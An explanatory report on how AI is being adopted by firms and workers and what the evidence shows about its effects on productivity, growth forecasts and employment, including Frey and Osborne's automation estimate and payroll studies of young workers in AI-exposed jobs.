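A model can't update a customer's account or send a prescription unless someone connects it to the right software. Anthropic's usage data suggest that the software around a model also affects how much work people leave to it. Anthropic compared ordinary chats and its office assistant Cowork with Claude Code, which works directly in a user's files. To get a blog post, people typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but gave Claude Code a single instruction. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided by itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher across all conversations and 0.26 points higher when both used the same type of model, Sonnet.

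The same type of model did more of the work by itself in Claude Code than in another product. The product may not explain the whole difference, because Claude Code's users may be more skilled or more willing to trust AI. Still, a practitioner who has only tried AI in a chat window may underrate what it could do with access to their files.

### When is automation worth the cost?

Connecting, testing and maintaining an AI system costs money even if the model itself is cheap. Suppose a company pays $50,000 to set up a system that saves $5 per complaint. The company recovers the money after 10,000 complaints. A company with 200,000 complaints a year reaches that number in less than three weeks, while one with 2,000 needs five years.

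Automation can be unprofitable even where it is technically possible. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on computer vision, software that interprets images. The researchers concluded that the work that would be economically attractive to automate accounts for less than 4% of what Americans earn from their labor. They also found that it often pays to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, because the last part costs the most to automate.

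The 4% figure doesn't apply to language models. A factory that wants software to find scratches on its products may need a custom system, whereas millions of customers share the cost of developing a general chatbot. But a company still has to pay to connect the chatbot to its systems and check its answers, and these costs don't fall just because the model gets better.

### Reorganizing the work

AI may also save little if a company adds it to a process designed for people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganize jobs and workplaces around AI. A Czech summary, AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), reports that the interviews covered almost 300 uses, and that tools which simply fitted into existing routines had mostly achieved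 almost nothing.

These companies were all Anthropic customers, and the interviewees were judging their own decisions. Companies may also have reorganized only where they already expected a large gain. Still, the explanation fits the software firm that He and colleagues studied, where output doubled as software took over much of the reviewing.

Factories had the same experience with electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't reach half until around 1920, and the large rise in productivity came in the following decade.

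A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Few wanted to do this while their old buildings were still usable.

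AI doesn't require a new building, so the comparison gives no reason to expect another 40-year wait. But even with a better model, managers still have to decide which steps to drop, who checks what, and which employees to retrain.

### How many workers and firms use AI?

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

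| Group | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, in any business function | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| US businesses in payment data, paying for AI | More than half | September 2026 |
| US workers, generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | Published February 2026 |

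The two lowest figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the figure for all firms, and Willison (2026) calculated the figure for large firms in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Every firm counts equally in the overall figure, and most firms are tiny.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes payments data from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The figure for workers comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) and includes people who use AI even though their employer has not adopted it. The 69% comes from a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues.

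Many news reports exaggerate the growth in AI use by comparing recent Census figures with the 3.8% from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (November 2023). The bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% about 11 months later.

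Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed answers to additional questions in the Census survey from November 2025 to early 2026. Of the firms with AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any. Only about 10% of businesses responded, so the figures could be off if interest in AI affected whether a firm answered.

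Managers have predicted their own firms' use of AI quite well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms said they planned to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. In April 2026, firms' answers suggested that use would rise from 18% to about 22% by fall, according to Bonney and colleagues. Actual use was slightly higher, at 24.6%. These forecasts were much easier than a developer's guess about time saved, because a manager asked about the next six months may already know what the firm has budgeted for.

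### Is AI spreading slowly or quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on speed. Laboratories can improve a model within months, but organizations change their habits, rules and responsibilities more slowly, especially where errors are dangerous.

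Using survey data, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet had reached only about 20% two years after people could first buy access to it, and personal computers had reached about 20% after three years.

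Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison favors AI, because someone who wanted a personal computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They also point out that, in the same research, people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Both sides can be right because one is counting first use of AI, which has spread unusually fast, and the other is counting deep use, which was still rare in early 2026. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

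Some evidence since then favors the faster view. AI companies' revenue has grown well beyond forecasts, and firms don't usually keep spending more on a tool they barely use. Individual companies can also change quickly. At one, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests within a year of a management order. That firm's work was already digital and automatic tests could catch many mistakes, whereas much of a hospital's work has neither advantage.

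AI may also remove some obstacles to its own adoption. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a billing system, and an agent that can use a computer through its ordinary screen interface may not need that software. But neither agent can change who is legally responsible for a refund or a prescription.

### Strong AI and ordinary growth

Many economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing the economy's growth rate much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described three possible levels of AI in 2030:

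- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents and paralegals.

AI counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Over ten years, an economy grows 28% at 2.5% a year and 22% at 2.0%.

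The economists expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI progressed rapidly. Their reasons included slow adoption, an aging population and possible infrastructure shortages. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had similarly modest expectations. They thought AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about half a percent a year. By contrast, the economy grows faster than it ever has in some of the scenarios in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, though these are possibilities rather than forecasts.

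Several years of growth above 4% that weren't a recovery from a recession would be strong evidence against the economists' main forecast. One good year wouldn't be enough, because growth varies for many reasons. Their forecast of growth under rapid AI progress can be tested only if that progress happens. It would then be wrong if growth stayed at 2% or reached 10%.

People could disagree even about whether progress has been rapid, because each scenario combines software, research, creative work and robots. For example, AI might surpass every freelance programmer by 2030 while robots still struggle with kitchen tasks.

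Growth of 2.5% would also not show why the economists had been right. AI could have improved less than they expected, or as much as they expected while firms were slow to use it. Surveys of how many tasks firms give to AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

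## Did the predicted job losses happen?

Predicting job losses is harder than predicting what AI can do, because losses also depend on how companies, customers and workers respond. The best-known estimate of jobs at risk, Frey and Osborne's 47%, is 13 years old, so economists can compare it with what happened to employment. Payroll and government records since 2023 may also show early effects of language models.

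### The 47% estimate

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They did not forecast job losses, but many readers thought they had. *Oops*, a post from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the 47% as the share of jobs that technology would likely eliminate. It then points out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013, which refutes that mistaken reading of the estimate.

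However, they wrote that high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". If so, these occupations should have grown more slowly than others. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested this on 701 US occupations. From 2013 to 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

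The exact probabilities predicted job growth somewhat better than the high-risk label did. On average, an occupation with a 0% probability of automation would have grown by 13.0%, and one with a 100% probability by 6.4%. This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

A simpler method explained job growth better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane divided work into four groups, according to whether it was routine or non-routine and mental or manual. Coelli and Borland found that routine mental occupations, such as office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. The four groups accounted for 8.2% of the variation in growth, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 8.4%. The probabilities added little because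 they largely repeated the older classification. Of the workers in routine mental jobs, 81% were in occupations that Frey and Osborne considered high-risk.

Before people used language models, a classification based on Levy and Murnane's ideas about rules predicted employment better than the newer ratings did.

One of Frey and Osborne's largest errors was rating personal care aides, who help people with tasks such as washing and dressing, as high-risk. Employment in the job nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than two million. Their theory that manual work is hard to automate did slightly better than their ratings. The third of jobs that needed the least manual skill and perception grew 6.3 percentage points more slowly than the middle third, but the third that needed the most grew no faster than the middle third.

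The 47% figure also depends heavily on the threshold for "high risk". Coelli and Borland calculated that lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% would increase the share of workers at high risk to 64%, while raising it to 90% would reduce the share to 31%.

ITIF compared the ratings with employment up to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker job growth, so the ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, whom ITIF lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the least at risk, fell by 8.9%. ITIF did not test whether the ratings add anything to the older classification, and the pandemic disrupted employment during this period.

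Both tests end before the release of ChatGPT, and the two-decade period Frey and Osborne gave runs until 2033. The tests show that the ratings predicted employment poorly in the early years, but not that the jobs are safe.

### Offshoring and government projections

Economists had made a similar mistake about jobs moving abroad. In the 2000s, Alan Blinder rated how easily companies could move American jobs to other countries, and about a quarter of jobs seemed vulnerable. When Adam Ozimek checked in 2019, employment in most of those occupations had grown. Like exposure ratings, Blinder's ratings described what was technically possible, but companies had many reasons not to move the jobs.

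The US government regularly projects employment in each occupation over ten years. Massenkoff examined these projections in *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). The projections were usually right about whether an occupation would grow or shrink, but they were little more accurate than assuming that past trends would continue.

Critics of such projections can be careless too. Thierer (2023), in *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, notes that in 2015 the government projected a loss of 814,000 manufacturing jobs between 2014 and 2024. He calls this too pessimistic because manufacturing gained 620,000 jobs between 2011 and 2021. But the gains from 2011 to 2014 came before the period the projection covers, so they can't be used to judge its accuracy.

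### How a job can grow after machines take over some of its tasks

Suppose AI lets a bookkeeper do 25% more work per hour. The change in the number of bookkeepers is then

(1 + growth in demand) / (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

If clients want no more bookkeeping than before, firms need 20% fewer bookkeepers. If demand grows by 25%, they need the same number, and if it grows by 50%, they need 20% more. Demand may grow because the work becomes cheaper, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

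The number of workers also depends on who is able to do the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson compare two jobs in which computers took over many routine tasks:

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

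(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that fewer people are trained to solve. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more skilled tasks, such as calculating prices, and left the counting, weighing and stocking of goods, which more people can do. A rating that counted only the tasks a computer could do might have given both jobs the same score.

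Other things also changed over those 38 years, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that computers may have reduced the number of accounting clerks in another way, by making them so productive that firms needed fewer. But their evidence extends beyond the two examples to 303 occupations, where rising skill requirements went with higher pay and falling employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, since employment tended to grow in occupations that gained tasks and shrink in those that lost them.

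When firms do need fewer people, they may stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. Suppose a firm hires 20 people a year at age 22 and keeps them all until they turn 65. It has 80 workers aged 22 to 25 and 860 in total. If it halves its hiring for two years, its youngest group will shrink by 25% but its total staff by only about 2%. Any early effect of AI on jobs should therefore be easiest to see among young workers. But a hiring freeze caused by high interest rates would look the same, so researchers need a comparison group.

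### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared young workers in jobs with different exposure to AI. They used records from ADP, a payroll provider, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by their exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*.

The data showed no sign of mass job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

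Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. From 2022 to 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs, up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

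Young software developers and customer support staff were among those affected. The pattern extends beyond technology jobs, because it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, the opposite of what one would expect from a wave of layoffs.

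How people use AI also seems to matter. Using Anthropic's records of Claude use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but not in the same way where people mainly use AI for help. Among young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, employment fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most.

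### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether several factors like these, rather than AI, could explain the relative decline in young workers' employment. In a sample of firms with records since 2018, employment of young workers in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The table shows how far this gap shrinks after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

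| Adjustment | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15.2 or 17.3, depending on the measure |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and education together | 8.0 (could be due to chance) |

Interest rates appear to explain almost nothing. But the measure of sensitivity to them uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

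Adjusting for education reduces the estimated effect of AI more than any other adjustment, and how to interpret this is disputed. Jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

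Studies disagree about how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weaker employment. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link.

Earlier overhiring explains part of the decline, but probably not the part since 2022. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, then returned to its earlier level by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their overhiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference.

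The largest doubt is whether the ADP payroll sample represents the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference.

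ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average firm. If small start-ups hired some of the young people that large firms turned away, the payroll data would exaggerate the national decline. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence that young workers at these firms have fared badly, but weaker evidence that young Americans in general have, or that AI is the cause.

### Did Danish firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

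In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured which Danish workers and workplaces used AI, rather than relying on exposure ratings alone. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, software development, accounting and law, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of each worker's pay and hours up to December 2024.

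One study compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The estimated effects were close to zero, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they were much more productive. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, which helps explain how AI could save time without reducing average hours.

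Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not hire fewer young people, or lose more of them, than other workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms adopting chatbots did not drive the decline. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for young workers' problems, because it compares workplaces by whether they actually encouraged chatbot use.

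Still, the comparison could miss some effects. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them for work, so the study partly compares heavier AI use with lighter use. A firm that uses AI well might keep its staff and take customers from competitors, which would then hire fewer people without using AI themselves. The records end in 2024, before coding agents became common, so they can rule out large effects of early chatbots in Denmark but not of the systems that firms used in 2026.

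Despite the null result for pay and hours, chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few moved to raise the average. People often change jobs for better pay, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

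A more recent American estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with about 33.4 million if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

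White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for just under half of the missing 1.5 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that the trend predicted but that never appeared. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

This comparison uses a trend line rather than workers or firms that did not use AI, so anything else that slowed office hiring after 2019 would also add to the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. A trend line based on different years would also give a different number.

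Their evidence on job advertisements is more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. As in the payroll study, the main problem seems to be a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. However, the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may have been unusually strong in these industries.

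Whatever the cause, some recent graduates have clearly had a hard time. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports new data suggesting that the job market for some of them, especially in computer science, is as tough as in a major recession.

### Half of all entry-level office jobs?

In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Humlum and Vestergaard cite both forecasts as examples of how widely experts disagree.

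Nothing close to Amodei's scenario had appeared in the payroll data by June 2026. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs had fallen by 11% in three and a half years, and even the 19% shortfall is far below the 50% in his scenario. But his five-year period runs until 2030, and the shortfall was still growing.

His forecast will be hard to judge even then. He said only that AI "could" do this, and age is an imperfect measure of whether a job is entry-level. If half of these jobs do disappear, economists will still have to work out how many would have disappeared anyway.
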